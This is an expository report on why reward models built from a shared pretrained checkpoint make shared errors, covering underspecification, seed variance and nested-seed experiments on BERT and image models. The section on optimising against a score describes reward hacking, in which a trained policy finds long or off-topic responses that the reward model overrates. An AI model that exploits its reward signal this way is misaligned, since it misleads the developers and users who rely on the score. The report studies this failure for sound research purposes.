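# Why reward models fine-tuned from one checkpoint share failures: underspecification and inherited pretrained features

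## Reward models, checkpoints and random seeds

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, or score, which should be higher the better people would judge the response. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several responses from a language model, or to train the model to write responses that score well. They use scores in place of human judgements because those are too slow and expensive to collect at the scale training requires. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries, then used a reward model to score the million summaries on which they trained their summariser.

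Most developers build a reward model by taking an existing language model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and training it further on records of which responses people preferred. Much of the field uses the same few starting models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that half of the top thirty entries on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, as of December 2024 were built on Llama-3.x models. Reward models with the same starting model give different scores to some unfamiliar responses and make the same mistakes on others. This happens partly because the preference data don't determine how every response should be scored, and partly because the models inherit features from their shared starting model.

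### From checkpoint to reward model

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining. Its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, start at random values, and training adjusts them until the network predicts text well, usually by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Stiennon's group used models pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. The weights saved after pretraining are a checkpoint. Fine-tuning continues the training from a checkpoint on a far smaller dataset, chosen for one task. Many checkpoints are fine-tuned on instructions or demonstrations before anyone turns them into reward models.

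The conversion itself is a small operation. Inside the network, every token of the text has a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, which the layers update in turn. The last layer of a language model converts these vectors into probabilities for the next token. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, the researchers removed that layer and trained the network to output a single number instead. The replacement is normally a linear layer, which multiplies each entry of the final token's vector h by a weight and adds up the results:

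r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the response and w the list of new weights. The final token comes after all the others, so its vector can carry information about the whole text. The standard recipe discards the outputs at every earlier token, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model of Stiennon and colleagues, h has 4,096 entries, so the new layer adds about four thousand random weights to a network that inherits billions of trained ones. Larger models use the same design. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with a linear layer on top.

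The training data are pairs. For a prompt x, a person has compared two responses and preferred y⁺ to y⁻. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

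L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

A pair that the model ranks correctly by two points adds 0.13 to the summed loss, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points adds 2.13, so the misranked pairs account for most of the change to the weights. Full fine-tuning changes the inherited weights as well as the new layer. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used low-rank adaptation, a now common variant that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the inherited weight matrices and learns a compact correction to them.

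The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, adding any constant C(x) to all the scores for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so two reward models can agree on every comparison and still give quite different scores. Anyone who wants to average or compare scores across models must first set a common zero point. Eisenstein's group added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, while Stiennon's group shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

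The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons". It recommends judging the model by its accuracy on held-out pairs and its effects in use, and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure.

### What the seeds control

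Training uses random numbers, and a seed is the value that determines them. Two seeds matter here, one for pretraining and one for fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning seed sets the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. It doesn't change the checkpoint, the preference data, or settings such as the learning rate. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) measured the two effects separately on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned the 340-million-parameter version 2,100 times across four classification tasks, combining up to 25 sets of starting weights with up to 25 data orders. Starting weights mattered about as much as data order, even though the new layer held only 0.0006% of the parameters. Fixing either one left the spread in validation performance almost as wide as varying both. The standard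 deviation was 6.9 percentage points on a task with 2,500 training examples, partly because some runs failed outright, and 0.28 points on one with 67,000. Stiennon's group allowed for this variation by training each of its reward models with three to ten seeds and keeping the one that did best on validation data.

The pretraining seed acts earlier and affects much more, because it sets the starting value of every weight in the network. It also sets the order of the pretraining text, but it leaves the architecture, corpus and training procedure unchanged. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 BERT checkpoints that differ only in this seed. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of Google's T5 model at each of three sizes. Their pretraining stopped before one full pass through the corpus, so the seed also changed, to some extent, which text each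 version saw.

Varying the pretraining seed takes a lot of compute. Each of the 25 BERT runs used sixteen of Google's TPU chips for four and a half days, and BERT is tiny by current standards. Researchers therefore mostly reuse released checkpoints, and Sellam and colleagues warned that a finding about one checkpoint may not hold for others produced by the same procedure. The same warning applies to reward models, because five reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed sample the randomness of fine-tuning five times but the randomness of pretraining only once. Switching from Llama to Gemma changes more than a new pretraining seed would, since the corpus, the architecture and the later instruction training also differ.

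### Optimising against a score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model's weights do not change, but the responses that reach the user come from a different distribution. A standard measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) starts from. The bound is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so moving further from the original distribution takes many more samples.

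Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which is called the policy in this setting. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for years usually PPO, proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers commonly subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the original model. One reason, according to Stiennon and colleagues, is that the penalty keeps the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model was trained on.

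Without enough restraint, the policy finds responses that score well and are bad. This is reward hacking, or overoptimisation. When Stiennon's group asked people to judge summaries from policies trained under weaker and weaker penalties, quality first rose and then fell, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the curve. They let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised against the small ones. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

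R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the size of the small reward model and its training set. The score peaks at d = α/2β and drops below its starting level beyond α/β. Gao's group settled on this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000. They also named a weakness of the set-up: reward models correlate substantially with one another. A mistake common to the gold model and the small ones would never appear in their curves.

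Part of the gap between score and quality is plain selection of noise. Suppose the score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed around zero. Among responses with score s, the average true quality is then

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If X and Z vary equally, only half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality, so on this account quality should keep rising with the score, but more slowly. To explain why quality would fall instead, Gao and colleagues looked to responses outside the training data, with length as their example. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, because nothing in the comparisons contradicts that rule. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds. Stiennon and colleagues found a bias towards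 length in practice. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the group's larger reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while human judges chose it 76% of the time.

Optimisation therefore normally moves responses away from the training data. High scores are rare among ordinary responses, so searching for them finds unusual responses, including some that the reward model overrates. Accuracy on a fixed set of test pairs gives limited protection against this. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark predicts best-of-n performance well, but that high accuracy is not sufficient for success in reinforcement learning.

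### Splitting the error

Reward models fine-tuned from one checkpoint on the same preference data, but with different seeds, are mostly all correct on familiar inputs. On some unfamiliar inputs they disagree, which is a result of underspecification. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) had already demonstrated underspecification in 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT. On other unfamiliar inputs, all the reward models are wrong in the same direction. Eisenstein et al. give a real example of each kind of failure from a chat assistant. In the first, a single reward model overrated an off-topic reply, an error that the other models' scores could correct. In the second, all the reward models gave a high score to a wordy reply that failed to answer the question.

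Disagreement is useful because it is visible. A developer can average the scores, or distrust a response on which they diverge. Unanimous error gives no such signal, so it matters where the unanimity comes from. A simple bookkeeping device helps. Let x now stand for a prompt and response together, p for the pretraining run and f for the fine-tuning run, and write the score as

r(x) = r*(x) + c(x) + u_p(x) + v_pf(x)

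The true reward r* is the score that careful human judgement would give on the same scale. This is an idealisation, because people disagree. The common error c is the error that remains after averaging over all pretraining and fine-tuning runs. The checkpoint error u_p is the additional average error of models fine-tuned from checkpoint p, and the run error v_pf is the remaining error specific to one fine-tuning run. These names are specific to this report.

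Averaging the scores of m runs from one checkpoint divides the variance of v by m but leaves c and u_p unchanged. Spreading the runs over k checkpoints also divides the variance of u by k, but still leaves c unchanged.

Suppose a user asks which of two trains arrives first, and the response is a long, neatly formatted list of travel tips that doesn't answer the question. Its true reward is −1, on a scale where an average response gets 0. Four hypothetical reward models score the response, two fine-tuned from checkpoint A and two from checkpoint B.

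| Reward model | True reward | Common error | Checkpoint error | Run error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, run 1 | −1.0 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| A, run 2 | −1.0 | +1.2 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| B, run 1 | −1.0 | +1.2 | −0.6 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| B, run 2 | −1.0 | +1.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

Both models from A place the list above average, and their mean is +0.8. If the rival in a best-of-2 contest is a short, correct answer that every model scores at its true value of +0.5, the pair from A picks the list. The mean of all four models is +0.2, and the correct answer wins. It wins in spite of the common error, which is still there at full size: a rival with a true reward of +0.1 would lose to the list. (The errors cancel exactly only because the example has round numbers. With two runs from each of two checkpoints, some of u and v would normally survive.)

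A developer who has only checkpoint A sees two positive scores 0.6 apart, and can estimate only the run error from that gap. The remaining error of 1.8 is the sum of c and u_A, and the developer cannot detect it with more runs from A. Human judgements of the response would reveal the total, but separating c from u_A requires a second checkpoint. The split also depends on which checkpoints are compared. A bias that comes from the T5 corpus is part of the common error if the checkpoints are pretraining seeds of a single T5 recipe, but may turn out to be a checkpoint error if the comparison also includes Llama and Gemma.

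## Equal test scores, unequal behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

The early evidence on fine-tuning seeds comes from classifiers. A classifier picks one of a few labels instead of returning a score, but developers build it from a checkpoint in the same way as a reward model. Classifiers are easier to study because each test item has a recorded right answer and a fine-tuning run takes little enough compute to repeat a hundred times.

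### A hundred fine-tunings of BERT

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the public base-size BERT checkpoint 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of premise-hypothesis pairs from several genres of English. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Training updated all the weights, and only the fine-tuning seed differed between runs.

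On 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the same models on HANS, where guessing would score 50%. HANS tests whether models rely on three rules of thumb. Under the lexical-overlap rule, a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. The subsequence rule also requires those words to form an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the constituent rule requires them to form a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. These rules often give the right answer on MNLI, where entailed pairs tend to share many words. For each rule, HANS has one category of pairs where the rule works and one where it fails, making six categories with five constructions each.

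Every run scored at least 93% in each of the three categories where the rules work. Where the rules fail, accuracy varied with the sentence construction. The table gives the lowest, mean and highest accuracy among the 100 runs for seven constructions, with an invented sentence pair to illustrate each. For all seven, the correct answer is that the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

| Construction | Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
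|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–object swap | The nurse called the baker. | The baker called the nurse. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The nurse beside the baker called the pilot. | The pilot called the baker. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Clause after "unless" and similar words | Unless the nurse slept, the baker called the pilot. | The nurse slept. | 14% | 41% | 70% |
| Clause after a verb | The pilot said that the nurse called the baker. | The nurse called the baker. | 2% | 17% | 42% |
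| Passive | The nurse was called by the baker. | The nurse called the baker. | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Reduced relative clause | The nurse paid on Friday slept. | The nurse paid on Friday. | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Clause after "or" | The nurse slept, or the baker called the pilot. | The baker called the pilot. | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The top rows show failures that depend on the seed. One run accepted every swapped sentence as entailed and another rejected two-thirds of them, yet their MNLI scores were at most 1.2 points apart. MNLI accuracy would therefore not have helped anyone choose between the two.

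The bottom three rows show failures that all 100 runs share. A model that always answered "entailment" would score zero on these items, and no run did much better. With passive sentences, the models accepted the hypothesis regardless of who had called whom, so they scored 99% or more when the hypothesis did follow. Average scores varied little between runs in five of the six categories, and every run did badly on two of those five. Scores varied widely only in the category that contains the swaps, from 5% to 55%.

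The runs also shared many errors on MNLI itself. All 100 runs were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on the same 526. An average run gets about 1,550 pairs wrong, so those 526 make up about a third of its errors. Two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average, so at most 6.9% of pairs can be right in one run and wrong in the other. Since each run is wrong on about 16% of pairs, more than three-quarters of one run's errors must also be errors in the other run. If the runs had made their mistakes independently, they would have shared only about 16% of their errors.

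Some of these unanimous errors are probably errors in the dataset. In one pair, the hypothesis attributes a hospital statistic to a report that the premise never mentions. The official label is entailment, but all 100 models disagreed, arguably correctly. Other examples require counting or knowledge of the world, such as the length of a forearm. In another, the hypothesis swaps the names of two horses, the kind of change that makes the lexical-overlap rule fail. The researchers had no explanation for a few errors, such as the failure to infer from "Clearly, yes" a longer sentence with the same meaning. Similarly, when every reward model contradicts a human preference label, either the models or the label may be wrong.

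The differences between runs could in principle come from many small, unrelated changes of mind. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, showed that they do not. Write Cᵢ = 1 if a run answers item i correctly and 0 otherwise. The variance of accuracy over N items then has two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

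The first sum is what independent changes would produce, and the second measures how far answers change together. Across ten fine-tunings of BERT, accuracy on MNLI had a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points, and independent changes alone would have given 0.18. On HANS the standard deviation was 1.51 points, against 0.10 from independent changes. Nearly all the variance on HANS came from items whose answers changed together, and these were mostly built from the same sentence template, so a new seed changes how the model treats a whole construction. Zhou's group also saw large jumps on some stress tests between neighbouring saved versions of a single run, while accuracy on MNLI hardly moved.

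### Underspecification

A common explanation for such failures was a mismatch between the training data and the intended use. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on surgical ink because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helped predict the label, so the most accurate model for that dataset had to use it and would fail on unmarked skin. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this a structural failure. They pointed out that if the data require the defect, two models trained identically should both have it, but in their experiments such models often had different defects.

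Their alternative starts from the set of functions that the training procedure could return. Let P be the distribution of the training data and ℓ the loss on one example. The risk of a predictor f is its expected loss on new data from P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

F* is the set of predictors whose risk is close to the lowest achievable. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. By definition, these predictors score almost equally well on held-out data from P, so testing on that data cannot distinguish them. They may still behave differently on other inputs, in which case arbitrary details of training, such as the seed, determine which behaviour a user gets. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) makes "close" precise with a reference model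 f₀ and a tolerance δ, and includes every model whose error rate is at most err(f₀) + δ. Statisticians call such a set a Rashomon set.

For a reward model, P is the distribution of preference comparisons and ℓ is the Bradley–Terry loss. If very long answers are rare in the comparisons, F* may contain two models that rank ordinary answers alike but rank very long answers in opposite orders.

D'Amour's group illustrated underspecification with a simple epidemic model. Each infected person infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days. Early cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The values β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 1.2, D = 1 both give growth of 0.2 a day and fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and about 1.5% in the second. The pair a fitting program returns depends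 on the value of D where its search starts.

The researchers could not list the members of F* for a deep network, so they sampled them. They retrained a model several times with different seeds, confirmed that held-out accuracy stayed nearly constant, and ran all the copies on stress tests. They judged the procedure underspecified if the stress-test results varied widely, held-out accuracy did not predict the variation, and the variation reflected systematic differences between the copies. Changing the seed is a small disturbance, so this method finds only some of the variation that F* allows.

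One of their cases was a medical model fine-tuned from an ImageNet checkpoint to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Ten copies differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies gave nearly identical risk estimates for the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones for the new type. The new-camera test had only 287 images, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation (one-sided p = 0.007).

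*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) later supported this suspicion of small test sets by estimating how much of the variation between runs would remain on an unlimited test set. For 1,000 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images, so the seeds that scored best on the test set mostly did so because of the particular images it contained. On sketches of the same objects, the standard deviation was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large. Jordan found one exception to the stability on familiar data. When he fine-tuned BERT-large 1,000 times on a small paraphrase task, true accuracy varied by 2.08 points, against 0.21 for BERT-base. Some fine-tuning is therefore too unstable to produce equal test scores.

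### Equal risk, different weak directions

A small model makes it possible to prove that equally good predictors can have different weaknesses. D'Amour's group used a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = θ · σ(Wx)

The input x is a list of d numbers. W is a matrix of random weights that training never changes, and σ sets negative values to zero, so σ(Wx) is a list of N random features of the input. Training adjusts only θ, the weights on those features. The true answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. With more features than training examples, infinitely many choices of θ fit the examples perfectly, and training finds the one with the smallest norm, or overall size.

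As the numbers of inputs, features and examples grow together, two predictors trained on independently drawn matrices W₁ and W₂ have indistinguishable risk on new data from the training distribution. They are nevertheless almost as different as two functions with that risk can be. For either predictor, there is a small fixed vector that roughly triples its risk when added to every test input but has little effect on the other predictor. The direction in which a predictor is weak depends on the random draw, and no test on data from the training distribution reveals it.

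The two predictors here have different features, whereas reward models from one checkpoint start with the same ones. To bring the example closer to that situation, suppose both runs use the same W and the same training data. The smallest θ that fits the data is unique, so both runs return the same predictor with the same weak direction, and repeated training would not expose the problem. Now suppose each run starts θ at different random values and follows the gradient of the squared error. Training then corrects only the part of θ that the examples constrain and leaves the rest at its starting value. The runs now differ in the unconstrained part but still share whatever the features and the data determine. Real fine-tuning also changes the features, so this is only an analogy, but it shows how the same procedure can produce both disagreement and shared weakness.

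### Image models with and without a shared checkpoint

One comparison in the same paper seems to test the effect of a shared checkpoint directly. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch on ImageNet. They also took one checkpoint of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. Both groups of models then classified the images in ObjectNet, which show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Disagreement below is the percentage of images that two models from the same group label differently.

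| Test set | Models | Error rate | Disagreement | Disagreement ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, from scratch | 24.1% | 16.0% | 0.66 |
| ImageNet | BiT, one checkpoint | 13.8% | 6.4% | 0.46 |
| ObjectNet | ResNet-50, from scratch | 74.1% | 50.9% | 0.69 |
| ObjectNet | BiT, one checkpoint | 48.0% | 25.3% | 0.53 |

The fine-tuned models disagree much less, but they also make fewer mistakes, and two models that are both right give the same answer. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found this in medical classifiers, where higher-capacity models gave fewer conflicting predictions because they were more accurate. Dividing disagreement by the error rate removes part of the effect of accuracy. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) provides a scale for interpreting this ratio. It is 0 if two models make identical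 errors and 2 if they never err on the same item. It equals 1 on average when the runs are calibrated as a group, meaning that 30% of the images that 30% of runs label as cats are cats, for example. For networks trained from scratch on small image datasets, the ratio was usually between about 0.8 and 1.

Both groups in the table have ratios below 1, and the fine-tuned models have the lower ratios. Shared errors from a shared checkpoint would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Disagreement includes cases where both models are wrong in different ways, so the ratio gives only a range for the share of errors that a second model repeats exactly. On ImageNet, that range is 34% to 67% for the models trained from scratch and 54% to 77% for the fine-tuned ones, so the ranges overlap. BiT also has a different architecture and was trained on far more images. The errors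 that remain in a more accurate model are also more likely to involve ambiguous or mislabelled images, on which any two models would fail together.

Other results are a further reason for caution. Jiang's group fine-tuned networks from an ImageNet checkpoint and tested them on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In most combinations of training and test style, the rate at which the models disagreed was close to their error rate, often closer than for networks trained from scratch. The group had expected the shared checkpoint to make disagreement rare. In D'Amour's own data, accuracy on images with artificially altered contrast varied more among fine-tuned models (a standard deviation of 1.9 points) than among those trained from scratch (0.8 points), but on pixelated images the fine-tuned models varied less.

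The comparison does show that the fine-tuning seed can change a model's answers considerably even when the checkpoint is shared, since pairs of BiT models disagreed on a quarter of ObjectNet. To measure the checkpoint's effect, one would have to pretrain BiT several times and compare models that share a checkpoint with models that don't.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether averaging the copies' predictions solves the problem. On ordinary ImageNet images, the average of a modest number of the ResNet-50 copies beat the best single copy. On pixelated images, even the average of all 50 never beat the best single copy, because some copies had learned something useful about pixelated images and averaging diluted their predictions with those of copies that had not. The researchers therefore recommended adding requirements that select the right members of F*, such as a stress test that matches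 the intended use. A developer can do this only after working out which behaviour to test.

### Seed variation in newer language models

Few researchers have repeated the hundred-run design on large language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which uses three seeds, notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning such models is expensive. Existing studies agree with the 2019 and 2020 results on run-to-run variation, but they provide less evidence about shared errors on unfamiliar inputs.

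Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) give the most detailed numbers on shared errors in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. For every pair of runs, they measured how often both gave the same answer and how often both were correct. On tasks with only two labels, the difference between these percentages is the share of items that both runs got wrong. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, both runs were wrong on 3.5% of items and the average error rate was 4.3%, so about four-fifths of one run's errors recurred in the other. The fraction was also about four-fifths on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (12.3% out of 15.0%), but only about two-fifths on COPA, where the model chooses the likelier cause or effect of an event (10.6% out of 26.8%). All these items resemble the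 training data, so the results show that, on familiar inputs, runs share most of their errors on some tasks and fewer than half on others.

Hamman's group fine-tuned larger models, T0 and FLAN-T5, to classify table rows written out as text, such as loan applications. Copies with similar accuracy gave conflicting answers on the same row. In a simplified version with two input numbers, the researchers could plot the whole decision rule. Each fine-tuned model had irregular patches of wrong answers inside regions where its answer should have been secure, and the patches moved when the seed changed. A model's confidence therefore poorly predicted whether another run would agree with it.

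*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless instruction data made every model tested more likely to produce harmful answers. This happened with every seed, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model ended with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. That gap reflects randomness in how the model generated its answers as well as differences in training.

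In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), models that failed on unfamiliar inputs again fitted the familiar task as well as models that succeeded. For most checkpoints, though, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. How much behaviour on unfamiliar inputs varies from run to run in today's largest models is still poorly measured.

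### Why shared errors need a further explanation

Underspecification directly explains why runs disagree. If some members of F* are right about an input and others are wrong, and the seed influences which member training returns, different runs will give different answers. This produces the run error v from the previous section.

A large F* means that many behaviours are compatible with a good test score, so on its own it would lead us to expect the runs to differ, not to all make the same mistake. When they do all make the same mistake, either no member of F* gets the input right, or some members do but training doesn't produce them.

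The first possibility is D'Amour's structural failure. If raters preferred longer answers even when the extra length added nothing, every reward model that predicts their choices well must reward length to some extent, whatever its seed or checkpoint. Wrong test labels can produce the same pattern of shared errors. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) defines an outlier as an item whose label none of the good models can predict correctly, and a mislabelled item can easily fit that definition. Errors that the data require are part of the common error c.

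The second possibility is that training produces some models in F* far more often than others. Suppose that F* contained both models that handle passive sentences correctly and models that ignore the passive, and that each run was equally likely to return either kind. The probability that all 100 runs would return models that ignore it would then be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Every run scored 4% or below on the passive sentences, so the procedure hardly ever returns a model that handles them, whether or not such a model could score 84% on MNLI. Researchers call this kind of systematic preference an inductive bias. It can come from the architecture, the optimisation method or the starting weights, and it cannot be inferred from F* alone.

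D'Amour's group found a possible example in hospital records. They trained 15 networks, five seeds for each of three designs, to predict acute kidney injury. All 15 did worse when the researchers shifted the recorded time of day, so all relied on it to some degree. A network trained without the time stamp then did just as well on ordinary held-out data. F* therefore contained a predictor that made no direct use of the time stamp, although none of the 15 ordinary runs had produced one. The example is imperfect because the other inputs still carried information about the time of day, which could be predicted from the new network's internal state with 85% accuracy.

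We cannot tell from McCoy's 100 models where their common preference came from, because they shared an architecture, a training set, an optimisation method and one set of pretrained weights. Their failure on passives could come from those weights, in which case another BERT checkpoint might not have it, or it could be an error that any BERT would make after training on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models would vary even more if the pretraining were repeated too. D'Amour's group repeated it to produce five BERT checkpoints, and scores on many stress tests differed systematically between checkpoints.

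## How much depends on the pretraining run

Researchers have to repeat the pretraining to test whether shared failures come from the checkpoint. Three groups did this with BERT in 2020 and 2021, and since 2024 others have done it with models that generate text.

### Separating the two seeds

The most informative of these experiments have a nested design. Researchers pretrain a model k times, changing only the seed, then fine-tune each of the k checkpoints n times, again changing only the seed. Models from the same checkpoint can differ only because of fine-tuning, so any extra difference between models from different checkpoints comes from pretraining.

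Let s be a number measured on a finished model, such as its accuracy on a stress test or its score for one response. The variance of s over both seeds has two parts:

Var(s) = Var_p(E_f[s]) + E_p[Var_f(s)]

Here E_f[s] is the average of s over all fine-tunings of checkpoint p. The first part is the variance between these checkpoint averages, and the second is the average variance among models from the same checkpoint. If s is a reward model's score, the two parts are the variances of the checkpoint error u and the run error v. An error common to every model adds nothing to either part.

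The variance of the k measured averages overstates the first part, because an average over n runs still contains 1/n of the run variance. Even if pretraining made no difference, the averages would not be identical. The F statistic allows for this:

F = n × (variance of the checkpoint averages) / (variance within checkpoints)

F is about 1 if pretraining makes no difference, and otherwise about 1 + n · Var(u)/Var(v). Solving for the pretraining share of the variance gives

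Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(v)) ≈ (F − 1) / (F − 1 + n)

### Gender stereotypes in five BERT checkpoints

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large five times on the same text and fine-tuned each checkpoint 20 times per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To test for stereotypes, the researchers took a sentence about a doctor walking and checked whether the model rated it more similar to the same sentence about a woman or about a man. They repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences in rating with the percentage of women in each profession in US labour statistics. A model that doesn't link professions to gender should show a correlation near zero. The second task was to identify which of two people a pronoun refers to, in sentences whose wording makes the answer clear regardless of gender.

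The table gives the results for both tasks and for MNLI, with the pretraining share calculated from F.

| Task | Measure | Range over 100 models | F | Pretraining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | Correlation with human ratings | 0.87 to 0.90 | 5.66 | 19% |
| Sentence similarity | Correlation with job statistics | 0.3 to 0.7 | 9.66 | 30% |
| Pronoun resolution | Accuracy | 96.0% to 96.5% | 48.98 | 71% |
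| Pronoun resolution | Correlation with job statistics | 0.26 to 0.51 | 7.91 | 26% |
| MNLI, genres seen in training | Accuracy | 83.4% to 84.4% | 1.71 | 3% |
| MNLI, other genres | Accuracy | 83.8% to 84.7% | 20.18 | 49% |

The pretraining seed therefore accounts for about 30% of the variance in stereotyping on sentence similarity and about 26% on pronoun resolution. The rest comes from differences between fine-tuning runs of the same checkpoint, which are the only differences a developer with one checkpoint can observe. The two sources are closer in size when measured in standard deviations. On sentence similarity, the standard deviation between checkpoints was about two-thirds of that between fine-tuning runs.

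The differences due to fine-tuning were partly systematic. D'Amour's group compared 20 fine-tunings of one checkpoint and found that the main pattern in how they disagreed about similarity accounted for 22% of the variation. Models at one extreme of this pattern treated "man" and "nurse" as close to contradictory, while models at the other did not. The variance also doesn't capture what all the models had in common. All 100 pronoun models had a correlation of at least 0.26, so they all relied on the stereotype to some extent.

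With only five checkpoints, the shares are rough estimates. A standard 95% interval around the 30% runs from about 10% to about 80%, and it rests on assumptions that D'Amour and colleagues thought their data probably violated. Pretraining explains 71% of the variation in pronoun accuracy, but that accuracy varied by only half a percentage point. The share is also not always larger on unfamiliar inputs. It was 16% for accuracy on HANS and 55% on a version of MNLI with spelling errors.

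The checkpoints already differed before any fine-tuning. The same researchers tested them on StereoSet, which checks whether a language model prefers stereotyped completions of a text. The five overall scores spanned 3.35 points, a wider range than that of the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, architecture and training data.

### Disagreement on single items

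Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, applied the nested design to single test items. They pretrained BERT ten times at each of five sizes and fine-tuned every checkpoint five times. For each item they counted an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0, and split the average error into three terms:

error rate = (average error)² + pretraining variance + fine-tuning variance

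These correspond to the common, checkpoint and run errors, but are computed from correctness instead of a score. For BERT-base on MNLI, the common term was 0.134, the checkpoint term 0.010 and the run term 0.043, so the common term made up 72% of the total. The other two terms are variances, and pretraining accounted for 19% of their sum in BERT-base, 14% in BERT-large and 32% in the smallest model. Across three tasks, the fine-tuning variance was two to eight times the pretraining variance, so fine-tuning caused most of the disagreement on ordinary test items.

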